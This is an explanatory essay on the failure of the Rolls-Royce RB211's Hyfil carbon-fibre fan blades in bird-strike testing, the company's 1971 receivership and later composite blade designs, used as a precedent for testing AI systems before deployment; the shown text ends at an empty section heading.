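# The Rolls-Royce RB211 carbon-fibre fan blades as a precedent for testing AI systems before deployment

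## What happened to the RB211's carbon-fibre fan blades, and why compare them with AI?

The Rolls-Royce RB211 is a British jet engine that entered airline service in April 1972 on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a three-engined wide-body airliner. Rolls-Royce originally designed its fan in Hyfil, the company's carbon-fibre composite. Lockheed chose the engine in March 1968 partly because the fan was expected to be much lighter than a metal one. During development in 1970, the Hyfil blades shattered when test engineers fired a bird carcass into them, and Rolls-Royce switched to titanium. Costs and delays mounted, and on 4 February 1971 the company went into receivership, in which an outside accountant took control of it on behalf of its creditors.

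The episode is relevant to AI because AI developers also release new technology that is not fully understood, often with customers waiting before anyone knows how it behaves under stress. Jet engines are known to swallow birds, so aviation authorities require manufacturers to put birds through an engine and meet a standard set in advance before it carries passengers. An AI developer could in principle list the hazards that a competent person could foresee, build a test for each, and hold the system back until it passes. Whether this approach would work for AI depends a good deal on what went wrong at Derby, where Rolls-Royce developed the engine, and the usual account is mistaken about a couple of important things.

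### Engines, composites and tests

A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and pushes the hot gas out of the back. A turbofan adds a large fan at the front, which sends most of its air around the hot core. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. A high ratio saves fuel because, for the same thrust, pushing a lot of air gently takes less energy than pushing a little air hard. It also requires a very big fan, and the RB211's was 86 inches (2.2 metres) across.

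The fan blades are at the front of the engine, so a bird that goes in hits them first. They also spin fast enough to pull very hard on the hub that holds them, so lighter blades also allow a lighter hub. This made composites, which are strong fibres held in a resin, appealing. Rolls-Royce's composite, Hyfil, was carbon fibre in epoxy, according to Reinforced Plastics' *Composites get in deep with new-generation engine*.

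The RB211 also had a new shaft layout. Other large turbofans of the time had two shafts, one inside the other, connecting the turbines at the back to the fan and compressors at the front. Rolls-Royce gave the RB211 three, so that each group of compressor blades could turn at the speed that suited it. This made the engine shorter and stiffer, but it also meant that the company had to prove a new layout and a new material at the same time.

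Before an engine may carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design meets the safety rules. In Britain in 1970, this was the job of the Air Registration Board. Certification includes a bird-ingestion test, in which engineers fire birds or substitutes into a running engine and compare the result with a criterion set in advance. The industry calls this the chicken gun test, and Reinforced Plastics gives the weight of the carcasses as 2.5 to 8 lb.

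The closest equivalent in AI is an evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Testers give the system a set of tasks or situations, record what it does, and score the results by a rule. Most modern AI systems learn from examples and tend to do best on cases that resemble those examples. Conditions that differ from those in a system's training or testing are called out-of-distribution. For example, a snowy night is out-of-distribution for a program that learned to spot pedestrians from daylight photographs, and nobody can predict from its daylight score how well it will do there.

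### How Rolls-Royce sold the engine

Rolls-Royce originally planned to learn from a test engine before selling a large turbofan. In the mid-1960s it designed the RB178 and built a demonstrator, an engine for trying out technology, which first ran in July 1966. The tests revealed a number of mechanical defects in the three-shaft layout, and the company then dropped the programme because it was short of money, according to *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2002), which draws on several histories of the firm. Rolls-Royce learned something from a smaller three-shaft engine, the Trent, but cancelled that too in 1968. Sir David Huddie, who ran the aero-engine division, later called the end of the RB178 "one of our biggest mistakes".

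Rolls-Royce did not think it could stay out of the market for large engines. Its chairman, Sir Denning Pearson, said that "not building one would certainly guarantee that we went out of business" (quoted in Lazonick and Prencipe). Boeing had turned down the RB178 for the 747 and chosen an engine from Pratt & Whitney. Forecasts showed sales of Rolls-Royce's existing engines falling from £58.9 million in 1969 to £3.5 million in 1975.

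Hyfil grew out of government research. Researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough found a way to make high-strength carbon fibre in 1963, and a state body licensed the process to Rolls-Royce and two other British companies, according to Times Higher Education. Rolls-Royce had also used compressor blades made of glass-reinforced plastic in the RB108, a small engine it designed in the early 1950s. A company spokesman told the trade paper AIN that Rolls-Royce flew composite fan blades on an older airliner engine, the Conway, in 1968 (*Engine OEM mulls composite fan blades*, 2008). Rolls-Royce therefore had some experience with composites when it made its promises, but on smaller engines than the RB211.

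The Hyfil blades would have saved about 300 lb per engine compared with the titanium blades that replaced them. On a TriStar, which had three engines, that came to about 900 lb, or roughly the weight of five passengers. Rolls-Royce's sales team, under Huddie, presented the Hyfil fan and the three shafts together as the reasons the RB211 would be lighter and cheaper to run than its rivals, with 40 per cent fewer parts.

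Price probably did more to win the order than any of this. Rolls-Royce first offered the engine at £203,000, against £250,000 from General Electric and £280,000 from Pratt & Whitney. Pratt & Whitney dropped out, General Electric came down to £240,000, and Rolls-Royce closed the deal by cutting its price to just under £200,000.

The final hours before the deal were hurried, according to the account that Anthony Wedgwood Benn, Minister of Technology at the time, gave the Commons in late 1970 (Hansard). At half past five on 27 March 1968, Rolls-Royce told him that Lockheed would go ahead with two airline customers instead of the three the government had required. Rolls-Royce wanted another £20 million of backing by ten that night, in case it had to build prototypes for a second aircraft maker as well. Just after eleven, Benn telephoned to authorise a £9 million guarantee. Lockheed announced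 the order on 29 March. In describing that evening, Benn talked about airlines and money but did not mention the fan. A month after the order, he told MPs that the state would carry about 70 per cent of the British share of the launching costs, subject to negotiation (Hansard, 1968).

Rolls-Royce agreed to a fixed price during a period of inflation for an engine that depended on technical breakthroughs, and it had to deliver every engine by November 1971 or pay penalties. Time's *Rolls-Royce*, written just after the collapse, reported a belief that the penalties could reach $300 million, more than 60 per cent of the company's last reported net worth. Nobody had published the penalty clauses, and one MP said that, according to his information, neither Lockheed nor the airlines had ever talked of invoking them. Philip Whitehead, a member for Derby, repeated the point in the debate of 26 February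 (Hansard, 1971).

Rolls-Royce sold the engines at a fixed price, although its costs were not fixed. Accounts differ on both the price and the size of the order. Lazonick and Prencipe give 450 engines, enough for 150 aircraft, but also quote a former Rolls-Royce engineer who wrote of 600. Time reported 540 engines at $840,000 each. That is £350,000 at the exchange rate of the day, $2.40 to the pound, far above the £200,000 in the British accounts. Perhaps Time's figure included the pod around the engine, or later price adjustments.

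### The bird test and the return to titanium

In Lazonick and Prencipe's account, which follows a 1971 book by Gray, the Hyfil blades failed the bird test. Engineers then reinforced the fibre along the leading (front) edge, which takes the impact, but this put new stresses on the root, where the blade joins the hub. Rolls-Royce could not strengthen one part without overloading the other, so it gave up the all-composite fan and returned to solid titanium blades with snubbers, small projections that brace neighbouring blades against each other. The change added 300 lb, which forced expensive redesign elsewhere in the engine.

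The fan may have shattered earlier than May 1970, the date given in popular histories, because a failure, a repair and a new problem caused by the repair must have taken some time. On 20 April, according to Hansard's *Rolls-Royce financial assistance* (1970), the MP Robert Sheldon told the Commons that a recent announcement of "certain difficulties with the carbon fibre technology" was causing concern. *Time* reported that managers decided that same month to forge the blades for the first few engines in titanium while they continued work on the fibre.

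Sheldon did not say what the difficulties were, and they may have been in manufacturing. But Time linked the April decision to blades that could not withstand hail or birds. Most likely, Hyfil had done badly in at least one impact test by April, and the May failure, if the date is right, came after Rolls-Royce had lost confidence in the material for its first deliveries. None of these accounts lists the tests with their dates, so the number of failures is uncertain.

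It is also unclear when the titanium work began. Rolls-Royce decided in April 1970 to fall back on forged titanium for the production blades, but somebody must have designed a metal blade before then, and historians of the engine describe the titanium fan as insurance that the company had been developing alongside Hyfil. The insurance was sensible, but it left Rolls-Royce paying for two fans at once, and EBSCO's summary of the affair notes that titanium had problems of its own.

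Rolls-Royce did not drop Hyfil in a single day. On 24 March 1971, with the company already in receivership, the responsible minister told the Commons that talks on a new contract assumed titanium blades, but that the use of Hyfil "at a later stage is not ruled out" (Hansard, 1971).

### Receivership, and what the engine cost

Rolls-Royce's finances had begun to worsen towards the end of 1969. In May 1970 it asked the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, a state body that lent to industry, for £10 million. The company made 3,500 people redundant, and Huddie left his post. By November the estimated cost of launching the engine had roughly doubled. The government promised £42 million in aid on top of the £47 million it had already agreed, and the banks added £18 million. *Sustained Innovation* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2004) attributes £8 million of the banks' money to the Bank of England and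 £5 million each to Midland and Lloyds. Lord Cole, who had just retired from Unilever, replaced Pearson as chairman.

According to Time, the new managers learned from a technical report in January 1971 that deliveries to Lockheed were expected to run six months to a year late, and from a financial report that the company was running out of money to meet its payroll. Lazonick and Prencipe quote a Department of Trade and Industry estimate that Rolls-Royce would need a further £110 million, compared with an estimate of £60 million the previous September. The Conservative government, which had come to office promising to stop propping up failing firms, declined to pay. It let the company fail and then nationalised the parts it considered essential.

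Estimates of the cost rose for years and are hard to compare because they cover different things. A May 1972 answer in Hansard (1972) is the most useful because it separates spending before the collapse from spending after it. A later answer in Hansard (1979) gives a total that excludes warranties.

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | £65.5 million | Launching costs of the RB211 | Lazonick and Prencipe |
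| April 1968 | £125 million | The RB211 and a larger sister engine, the RB207, together | Hansard |
| November 1970 | £135 million | Launching costs of the RB211, revised | Lazonick and Prencipe |
| February 1971 | £170 million | Research and development, as last quoted in the Commons | Hansard |
| May 1972 | £225 million | About £100 million spent before the collapse, £125 million expected after it | Hansard |
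| February 1979 | £160 million | Development and launch spending to December 1978 | Hansard |

The last figure is lower than the one before it, which cannot be right if both cover the whole programme. According to the 1979 answer, the government had fully funded development under a 1971 agreement, so the total may count only what the state spent from then on, though this is a guess. A different series, for a run of 555 engines, fell from £170 million in a White Paper of January 1972 to £142 million in Hansard (1974), where the minister cautioned that the two sums were not fully comparable. For launching costs alone, it is safest to say that the estimate doubled before the collapse and had more than tripled by 1972.

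The engine itself eventually succeeded. A technical study for the government concluded that six more months and a further £120 million would solve its problems. Retired Rolls-Royce engineers, including Sir Stanley Hooker, came back to finish it for the new state-owned company, and Lockheed agreed to pay more per engine. By May 1971 the government estimated further support for development and production at £130 million, according to Hansard (1971).

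The engine was certified in early 1972, though sources disagree on this date too. The date usually given is 14 April, but *Development and modifications of the RB211 engine* (1972), an article in an engineering journal, reports that both the British and the American authorities certified it in February. The two dates may refer to separate approvals. Eastern, the first airline to fly the TriStar, began service before the end of April, about a year after Rolls-Royce had first planned to have the engine certified.

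### How much of the collapse was down to the blades

An editor's note in AIN repeats the short version of the story, in which the failure of the carbon-fibre fan bankrupted Rolls-Royce. People at the time were less sure. NZPA-Reuter's *Rolls-Royce Crash*, a wire report from the day after the receivership, gave the cause as the 1968 contract with Lockheed. Some weeks earlier, *Rolls-Royce Government Bails Out U.K. Industry's Fallen Idol* (1970), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, had blamed management for having more engines under development than any American company would attempt. Lazonick and Prencipe call the problems technical, financial, managerial and contractual. They are surely right, but they do not say how much each contributed.

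Because the Hyfil blades failed their bird test, Rolls-Royce needed a second fan programme and a round of redesign. The engine became heavier, and the company lost months that it could not spare under a contract with penalties.

Yet a good fan probably would not have saved the firm, because Rolls-Royce seems to have budgeted too little for the engine as a whole. The original estimate for the RB211 was £65.5 million. Whitehead told the Commons that a final bill of about £200 million would be roughly what General Electric had spent on the military and civil versions of its competing engine, the CF6, together. He was defending his constituents' employer and the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Rolls-Royce had budgeted about a third of what it took to develop a large new turbofan.

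The selling price was also too low. Time magazine put the production cost at $1.1 million an engine and the loss at $260,000, which comes to about $140 million over 540 engines. Some of that loss must have come from the change of blades, since titanium and rushed work both cost money. Much of it must also have come from inflation and from Rolls-Royce's decision to cut its price to beat General Electric.

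Rolls-Royce had other problems besides the fan blades. The three-shaft layout was unproven because the demonstrators meant to prove it were gone. Lockheed's aircraft grew during design, and the thrust it needed rose from 33,260 lb to 40,600 lb by the time of the order and later to 42,000 lb, twice what Rolls-Royce's largest previous engine produced. The firm had bought its domestic rival, Bristol Siddeley, for £63.6 million in 1966, £26.6 million of it in cash, and did not make the profits it expected from the purchase. Adrian Lombard, the director of engineering and by all accounts the firm's best trouble-shooter, had died suddenly.

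Rolls-Royce had recovered from bad starts before. It had designed the Dart, an engine of the previous generation, to weigh 600 lb and give 1,000 lb of thrust, but the first prototype weighed 1,000 lb and gave 600 lb of thrust. The company fixed it, and the Dart powered the first turboprop airliner in regular service. With the RB211 it had far less time and money to do the same. Huddie said in a 1999 interview that flight engines four months late were tolerable and that "the deplorable thing was the cost". He added that the accountants "never got cash-flow into our heads".

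Two government-appointed inspectors seem to have reached a similar view. According to Whitehead's summary in Hansard (1973), their August 1973 report found that the engine was likely to be a technical success when the receiver took over. If so, Rolls-Royce ran out of money while its engineers were on the way to solving the problem. The blades look like one substantial cause among several, and probably a smaller one than the contract. Lazonick and Prencipe do not split the overrun by cause, so any percentage would be a guess.

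Rolls-Royce ran the test that the blades failed, and the company would have been in serious trouble even if they had passed. This matters for the comparison with AI because people often cite the RB211 as a case of one missed test destroying a company.

### What "untested" can mean

The Hyfil blades did not fail in the air with passengers aboard, though some people remember it that way. The RB211 entered service with titanium blades, two years after the bird tests. Reinforced Plastics writes that Rolls-Royce "used composites in a turbofan engine" in the early 1970s, which a reader could take to mean in service. There were also rumours in 1970, when the MP Peter Bessell asked the government whether Hyfil blades had been fitted to two VC10 airliners. One had crashed in Nigeria in November 1969, and the other had lost part of an engine after leaving Heathrow a week later. The minister said that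 neither had been fitted with them.

Rolls-Royce knew that a bird test was required and carried it out. Its American competitor, General Electric, had the same kind of worry about carbon fibre. It chose an engine for its own carbon-fibre fan blades in 1969, and *Graphite Fan Blade Development*, a progress report on that programme, treats the ability to take damage and still produce power as a condition for flying such blades.

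Bessell had also asked the government to ground any aircraft of the British Overseas Airways Corporation, the state long-haul airline, whose fans contained experimental materials. Goronwy Roberts, a minister at the Board of Trade, refused on 11 May 1970, the month in which the fan is usually said to have shattered. He said that the Air Registration Board had to approve any engine, that a new fan material had to complete substantial ground running and meet the airworthiness requirements, and that Hyfil blades had satisfactorily completed "over 17,000 hours of operation" (Hansard, 1970).

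There is no reason to doubt the 17,000 hours that Roberts cited. Suppose, generously, that the blades never failed in that time. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* hours without a failure one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. For 17,000 hours, that limit is one failure in about 5,700 hours. Lockheed's 450 engines, if each flew eight hours a day, would together run 3,600 hours daily. The record was therefore compatible with a blade failure somewhere in the fleet every day or two.

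That calculation also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones, which would not have been true for bird strikes. An engine meets no birds on an ordinary endurance run and very rarely meets a large one in flight. Roberts did not say how the hours divided between ground and air, or between engines. A good share may have come from the Conway, an older and smaller engine that had flown with composite blades in 1968. In AI terms, a heavy bird striking an RB211 fan was out-of-distribution for the record he cited. More hours of the same kind would have made the estimate for ordinary running more precise without reducing the uncertainty about bird strikes.

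A few months later Benn, by then in opposition, conceded that critics might call it unwise of Rolls-Royce to rely on Hyfil "when it was partly untested", though he did not make that judgement himself. "Partly untested" is a good phrase, but it can describe at least three different situations.

- Nobody has tested the product against the hazard at all, because nobody thought of it or nobody was obliged to.
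- The developer has tested the product, and it has passed, but in conditions easier than the hazard itself.
- The developer runs the right test, at full severity, but only after it has sold the product and promised a date.

Rolls-Royce did not neglect testing altogether. During the 17,000 hours, it tested the blades in conditions that were easier as far as birds were concerned. Across the programme as a whole, testing came late. Rolls-Royce signed with Lockheed in March 1968, and the bird results that led it to abandon Hyfil became public about two years later, when the price, the delivery dates and much of the design already depended on the fan. Engine makers normally took orders before certification, but Rolls-Royce took this one with unusually little development work done, after stopping the demonstrators that might have exposed the problem while it was still cheap to fix.

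However, the defects that the RB178 tests revealed came from the three-shaft layout, so keeping the demonstrator running would have helped the blades only if Rolls-Royce had fitted it with Hyfil blades and fired birds at it. The company also flew the RB211 less than it had planned. According to Dunnell's *Three's Company*, it borrowed a VC10 from the Royal Air Force as a flying test bed, intending to fly 1,000 hours in nine months, but flew under 217 hours in five and a half years.

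The distinction matters for AI because each problem needs a different fix. If developers never test for a hazard, they need a better list of hazards. If an AI system passes evaluations that are gentler than real use, the evaluations need to be harsher. Adding more easy questions would help about as little as running the engine for more hours without birds. If the right evaluation comes after a company has announced a launch date and signed up customers, the test itself may be good, but the company needs to run it before making those commitments.

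Late testing still protected the public. No passenger flew on an RB211 with a Hyfil fan, because the engine could not enter service without certification, and Rolls-Royce's orders did not count towards that. The losses fell on shareholders, taxpayers, the 3,500 people who had lost their jobs before the collapse, and suppliers, some of whom had not been paid for three or four months. An AI company that sells first and tests later would run the same commercial risk. Its users would be as safe as the TriStar's passengers only if a failed test could keep the system out of use.

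## Why did the blades break, and how did later ones pass?

Rolls-Royce's Hyfil blades had run for thousands of hours before birds broke them. Histories of the RB211 give little detail about where the cracks started or how far they ran. Better evidence on how such blades fail comes from American engineers, who spent much of the 1970s hitting similar blades with pigeons, ducks and lumps of silicone foam. Their reports and later work on the physics of bird strikes explain fairly well how a strong, light and durable blade could still break when it hit a bird.

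### What happens when a bird meets a fan

A bird enters the engine at roughly the forward speed of the aircraft, and the fan blades, crossing its path several times faster, cut it into slices. *Dynamic Loading on Turbofan Blades Due to Bird-Strike* (Sinha, Turner and Jain, 2011) gives typical speeds of 70 to 120 metres per second for the bird and 200 to 400 for the blade's edge at the point of impact.

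Each slice is as thick as the distance the bird travels before the next blade comes round. Engineers usually treat the bird as a cylinder lying along the axis of the engine, which gives a simple formula for the mass of one slice:

*m* = *M* × *V* ÷ (*N* × *n* × *L*)

Here *M* is the mass of the bird, *V* its speed into the engine, *N* the number of blades, *n* the number of revolutions per second and *L* the length of the bird. A faster aircraft makes the slices heavier, and a faster fan or one with more blades makes them lighter. The result is slightly too low because the edge of a real blade bulges during the cut and cuts a larger slice.

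The slice loads the blade in two stages. First the leading edge strikes it, which takes well under a thousandth of a second. Then the slice slides across the blade's concave face to the rear edge, pushing on the blade for perhaps another thousandth or two. According to Sinha and colleagues, the first stage usually produces the largest load. A common laboratory test, firing a bird flat into the middle of a panel, is therefore easier on a blade than a real bird strike.

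Flesh can break a blade because its softness hardly matters at these speeds. *Bird Impact Forces and Pressures on Rigid and Compliant Targets* (1978), a University of Dayton Research Institute study for the US Air Force, reports tests in which birds weighing from 60 grams to 4 kilograms were fired at instrumented targets at speeds from about 50 to over 300 metres per second. The birds behaved as a fluid, and none of the measurements suggested that they bounced.

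An impact of this kind begins with a shock. The front of the bird stops dead against the target while the rest is still arriving, and for an instant the pressure reaches 100 to 500 megapascals in a head-on hit. (One megapascal is about ten times atmospheric pressure.) The shock fades as flesh escapes sideways. The remainder of the bird then flows onto the surface like water from a hose, until there is none left. During this steady flow, the pressure at the centre is approximately

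*P* = ½ρ*v*²

where ρ is the density of the bird and *v* is the speed at which it meets the surface, counting only the part of the motion at right angles to it. The institute measured the density by immersing chickens in water, with detergent to get rid of the bubbles in the feathers. They came out at 0.95 grams per cubic centimetre, a little lighter than water.

A worked example gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. It uses the RB211's fan diameter of 2.2 metres but takes most of the other numbers from comparable engines, so it does not reconstruct the 1970 test. The blade count comes from General Electric's *Impact Resistance of Composite Fan Blades* (1974), which concerns the TF39, the engine of the C-5A military transport.

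- The bird weighs 1.8 kg (4 lb), within the range of test carcasses that Reinforced Plastics gives.
- At the density that the University of Dayton Research Institute measured, a cylinder of that mass, twice as long as it is wide, is 0.21 metres long. The two-to-one shape is the one that Sinha and colleagues use.
- The bird enters at 100 metres per second, also their figure.
- The fan has 25 blades, like the TF39.
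- It turns 60 times a second. This is an assumption, chosen because it makes the blade move at about 300 metres per second at a point 0.8 metres from the shaft, in the middle of the typical range.

The mass of a slice is then 1.8 × 100 ÷ (25 × 60 × 0.21), or about 0.57 kg (20 ounces), so the blades cut the bird into just over three such slices. The result varies moderately with the assumptions. A slice would be 15 ounces with 33 blades, and 14 ounces with 25 blades and a bird entering at 70 metres per second.

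Sinha and colleagues give the speed at right angles to the blade as about 200 metres per second. The pressure is half the bird's density (950 kilograms per cubic metre) times the square of that speed, which is 19 million pascals, or nearly 190 times atmospheric pressure. Over the cross-section of the bird, the force is very roughly 180 kilonewtons, the weight of 18 tonnes, for about a third of a millisecond. Their much more careful model gives a peak of 233 kilonewtons for a 2 kg bird hitting an imaginary fan 3 metres across, so the rough figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

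### Why carbon fibre splits and titanium bends

A carbon-fibre blade is a stack of thin sheets, or plies. In each ply the fibres run parallel through the resin, and the designer lays successive plies at different angles. In General Electric's blades, the fibres in some plies ran straight up the blade, and those in others were angled 22 degrees to one side or the other.

The fibres are extremely strong along their length, but only resin holds one layer to the next. General Electric tested each batch of its carbon and epoxy before use. Samples broke at about 290,000 pounds per square inch when bent along the fibres, but their layers sheared apart at only about 12,000.

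In normal operation, the fan's spin pulls each blade outwards, roughly along its fibres. A slice of bird hitting the blade pushes it sideways. As the blade bends, its layers, or plies, tend to slide over each other like cards in a bent pack, and the resin has to prevent that sliding. If the push is too hard, the resin gives way and the plies separate, which engineers call delamination. The resin can also crack within a ply, between undamaged fibres.

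Delamination makes a blade less stiff because bending stiffness rises with the cube of thickness. If a sheet splits into two loose layers of equal thickness, each has an eighth of the original stiffness, and the pair has a quarter. One of General Electric's carbon blades naturally vibrated 62 times a second before a pigeon hit it and 47 times a second afterwards. If its weight hardly changed, it had lost about two-fifths of its stiffness.

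Titanium is weaker than carbon fibre along the fibres, but it stretches much further before it breaks. *Diffusion Bonding Aeroengine Components* (Fitzpatrick and Broughton, 1988), an account of Rolls-Royce's later blades, gives the titanium alloy's minimum strength as 930 megapascals and its minimum stretch before breaking as 8 per cent. Dividing the strength of General Electric's carbon-fibre samples by their stiffness suggests that they broke after stretching about 1.6 per cent.

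What counts in an impact is the energy that a material can absorb before it breaks, which is roughly the area under a graph of load against stretch. For the carbon samples this comes to about 16 million joules per cubic metre, and for the titanium about 70 million. So a titanium blade could soak up around four times as much energy as a carbon one of the same shape, despite having less than half the strength. This is a crude comparison, and it flatters the carbon, since it assumes that all the load runs along the fibres. (Per kilogram the gap is much smaller, because titanium is nearly three times as dense.)

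After a bird strike, a metal blade may have a permanent bulge in its leading edge. The bulge blocks some of the air and reduces thrust, but the blade remains in place. Metal blades need room to bend, however. General Electric noted that titanium blades with braces between them, like the snubbers on the RB211's, had been damaged in service by impacts that an unbraced blade withstood, because the braces stopped the blades from flexing.

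The mechanics also explain why the root of the Hyfil blades became overloaded when Rolls-Royce reinforced their leading edge. The hub holds a blade only at its root, so a bird strike near the tip acts on the root through a long lever. An edge that crumples absorbs some of the energy and lets some of the bird past. A stiffer edge stays whole and passes more of the blow to the root, where the plies already have to spread and curve to fit the slot in the hub.

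General Electric's tests may show the same trade-off. Two of its panels split when hit by a 3-ounce simulated bird, and the engineers found that the protective nickel on the leading edge was thicker than specified. They suspected that this had made the edge too stiff. When they remade the panels with the specified thickness, both held up better against the same bird, though an 8-ounce one then destroyed them. Two panels are not much evidence, but the result fits what happened at Derby.

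### The American tests

General Electric did this work for NASA between July 1972 and May 1974. It already had a design for a composite version of the TF39 blade and the tools to make it. It built five blades from carbon and epoxy and five from boron and epoxy.

Eight of the ten went into a rig the engineers called the whirligig. A 1,000-horsepower motor spun a single blade, balanced by a dummy, until its tip reached 800 feet (244 metres) per second. The chamber held helium, which causes less drag and heating than air. The bird sat in a cup on a spring, outside the path of the blade. An explosive bolt released the spring, the cup jumped forward within a hundredth of a second, and the blade cut a slice up to 2½ inches thick from the bird. Cameras recorded it at 4,500 frames a second.

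Gravel and 2-inch balls of ice did no significant damage, but slices of bird weighing 5 to 6 ounces were enough to cause local damage in either material. Blades of both materials could take an 11-ounce slice, the equivalent of half a 22-ounce bird, without breaking off. Beyond about 12 ounces, they snapped at the root.

A blade could survive "without breaking off" and still be badly damaged. The carbon blade that took an 11-ounce slice of pigeon had a crack all the way around its root, and the plies had separated from there to halfway up the blade. A boron blade that took 10 ounces had damage throughout its interior. Much of this damage was invisible from outside, and the engineers found it with ultrasound. In the worked example above, each full slice weighed 20 ounces and the blade was moving faster than General Electric's. If the Hyfil blades were anything like General Electric's, their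 failure is not surprising.

General Electric concluded that all-carbon and all-boron blades with a rigid root were unsuitable replacements for metal ones. That was probably right, but the comparison with metal was limited. The only titanium blade tested in the whirligig was hit with an 8-ounce slice, which left it essentially undamaged. The programme never tested titanium with the 12 ounces that broke the composites.

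The company then tried adding glass fibre to the carbon, because glass stretches further before it breaks, and in one design it also added Kevlar, a tough synthetic fibre. To compare the mixes cheaply, it first fired simulated birds from a gas gun at stationary panels, each a copy of the outer 12 inches of the blade. These tests were much harsher than the whirligig tests, because a short panel clamped at one end cannot flex like a whole blade. The engineers concluded that the panel tests could be used to rank materials but not to predict how much damage a blade would suffer in an engine.

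The two best recipes were used in six full blades, which performed much better. A second American company, Hamilton Standard, took a different approach. *Fiber Composite Fan Blade Impact Improvement* (Graff, Stoltze and Varholak, 1976) describes nine blades that the company made and tested for NASA between July 1974 and November 1975. Hamilton Standard's previous design, with boron and epoxy skins, had withstood a 10-ounce slice with moderate damage, much like General Electric's. The new design replaced the epoxy with aluminium, because metal holds layers of fibre together better than resin does. The skins covered a solid titanium spar, with aluminium honeycomb in the gaps and a nickel-alloy sheath on the leading edge.

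Hamilton Standard also dealt with the root directly, by holding the blade in a joint like those on variable-pitch propellers. The joint normally stayed fixed but could rock by up to 16 degrees when a heavy bird struck, which reduced the peak bending stress in the blade.

The table gives the heaviest slice after which a blade of each type was still attached.

| Type of blade | Slice | Condition afterwards |
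|---|---|---|
| Carbon and epoxy | 11 oz | Crack round the root, plies separated to mid-blade |
| Boron and epoxy | 10 oz | Internal damage throughout |
| Carbon and glass | 20 oz | Plies separated throughout |
| Carbon, glass and Kevlar | 24 oz | Plies separated throughout |
| Boron and aluminium on a titanium spar | 27.8 oz | No more than 3.2 per cent of weight lost |

General Electric's mixed-fibre blades withstood bird slices about twice as large as the all-carbon ones did, and the company thought they made composites viable for fans. But it conceded that only an engine test could show whether the damage was acceptable. This was a big reservation, because a blade that stays on after its plies have all separated will not push much air, though it is still far better than a loose blade, which can wreck the engine. One simulated bird tore the whole metal edge off a blade, and a carbon-and-glass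 blade broke off at the root when hit by a 27-ounce slice.

The Hamilton Standard blades were damaged much less. Across eleven tests at two angles, unbonding never exceeded 1.1 per cent of the blade's area. In one test the engineers locked the root to stop it rocking, and the blade lost 4.7 per cent of its weight, compared with at most 3.2 per cent when the root could rock. The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on a single test. Graff and colleagues judged from rig tests, without running the blades in an engine, that all nine would have met the American authority's guidelines for medium and large birds.

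The toughness also added weight. The blade weighed 5.18 kg, 26 per cent less than a solid titanium blade of the same shape, which weighed 7.00 kg. The company expected to increase the saving to 48 per cent by slimming down the spar, but the slimmer blade existed only as a calculation and had not been tested against a bird strike.

### What changed in later blades

Rolls-Royce eventually solved its problem with a lighter metal blade. Its wide-chord fan blade is made of hollow titanium and is broader from front to back than earlier blades. Fitzpatrick and Broughton, who worked for the company, describe two titanium skins with a thin-walled titanium honeycomb between them. When a blade bends, its outer faces carry most of the load, so metal in the middle adds weight but little strength. The extra breadth steadies the blade in the airflow, so it doesn't need the braces that kept blades on earlier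 fans from flexing but disrupted the airflow.

The hard part was joining the three pieces. Rolls-Royce plated the inner faces of the skins with copper and nickel, then heated the assembly under light pressure in a vacuum. Neither the plating nor the titanium would melt alone at that temperature, but as they mixed they formed an alloy that melted. The alloy then set, and the copper and nickel spread into the titanium until the joint was about as strong as the metal around it. The blade first appeared on the RB211-535E4, a version of the engine certified in 1984 for the Boeing 757.

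Fans with wide-chord blades usually have fewer of them, so each blade takes a heavier slice of the bird. By the slice formula, reducing the number of blades by a third makes each slice 50% heavier, other things being equal. A wide-chord blade therefore has to be tougher than the narrow one it replaces to withstand a bird strike equally well.

General Electric returned to carbon fibre with the GE90, which entered service on the Boeing 777 in 1995 with a fan more than 3 metres across. It was the first large airliner engine to enter service with carbon-fibre fan blades, a quarter of a century after Rolls-Royce had hoped to do it with Hyfil. The GE90's blades addressed both main weaknesses of the 1970s designs. The resin was an epoxy toughened with additives that make a crack use up more energy as it spreads between plies. A titanium strip covered the leading edge, so that the metal cut into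 whatever struck the blade and spread the force of the impact over the composite behind it.

Rolls-Royce itself later returned to carbon-fibre fan blades. In 2014 it flew blades with titanium edges on a modified Trent 1000, one of its current airliner engines. It then built larger ones for the UltraFan, a demonstrator engine with a fan 140 inches (3.6 metres) across, which first ran at Derby in 2023 and reached full power later that year. As of 2026, the UltraFan's blades had not entered airline service. Modern blades share a basic material with Hyfil, but the resin, metal edge and design methods are all different, so the GE90's success does not mean that Hyfil was nearly good enough.

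### Why good results elsewhere gave no warning

By 1974, General Electric considered most problems with composite blades generally under control, including vibration, manufacturing, quality, erosion and damage from ice and small objects. Progress on bird strikes had been "much slower".

Even a test with a bird could mislead if the bird was too small. General Electric chose its TF39 design partly because earlier versions had suffered minimal damage in starling strikes, which it took as a promising sign for larger birds. It used a 3-ounce dummy to represent a starling. The blades began to suffer at 5 or 6 ounces and broke at about 12, and General Electric could not have determined those limits from the starling result.

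Flying hours were no better a guide to whether a blade would survive a bird strike. Randall (1978), in *TF30 Third-Stage Composite Fan Blade Service Program*, reports on boron and aluminium blades that Pratt & Whitney made 40 per cent lighter than the titanium ones they replaced. The blades spent 17 months in an F-111D military jet at Edwards Air Force Base and flew for 184 hours with no limits on how the pilots used the aircraft. Afterwards inspectors found only surface cracks near the roots of some blades. The blades had done well under the ordinary loads of flight, but they formed the third row of the fan, behind two others that would meet a bird first. Pratt & Whitney ran separate bench tests with large objects.

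Rolls-Royce's titanium joints showed the same gap between strength and impact resistance. Fitzpatrick and Broughton compared sound joints with ones in which the copper and nickel had not spread far enough into the metal. A poor joint broke at 960 megapascals under a steady pull, above the 930 required of solid titanium, and its resistance to repeated loading was only 10 per cent lower. But it absorbed just 5 foot-pounds of energy when struck sharply, against 12 for the solid metal. Rolls-Royce relied on impact tests to judge its joints because a strength test alone would have passed the poor ones.

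## How is an engine certified against birds?

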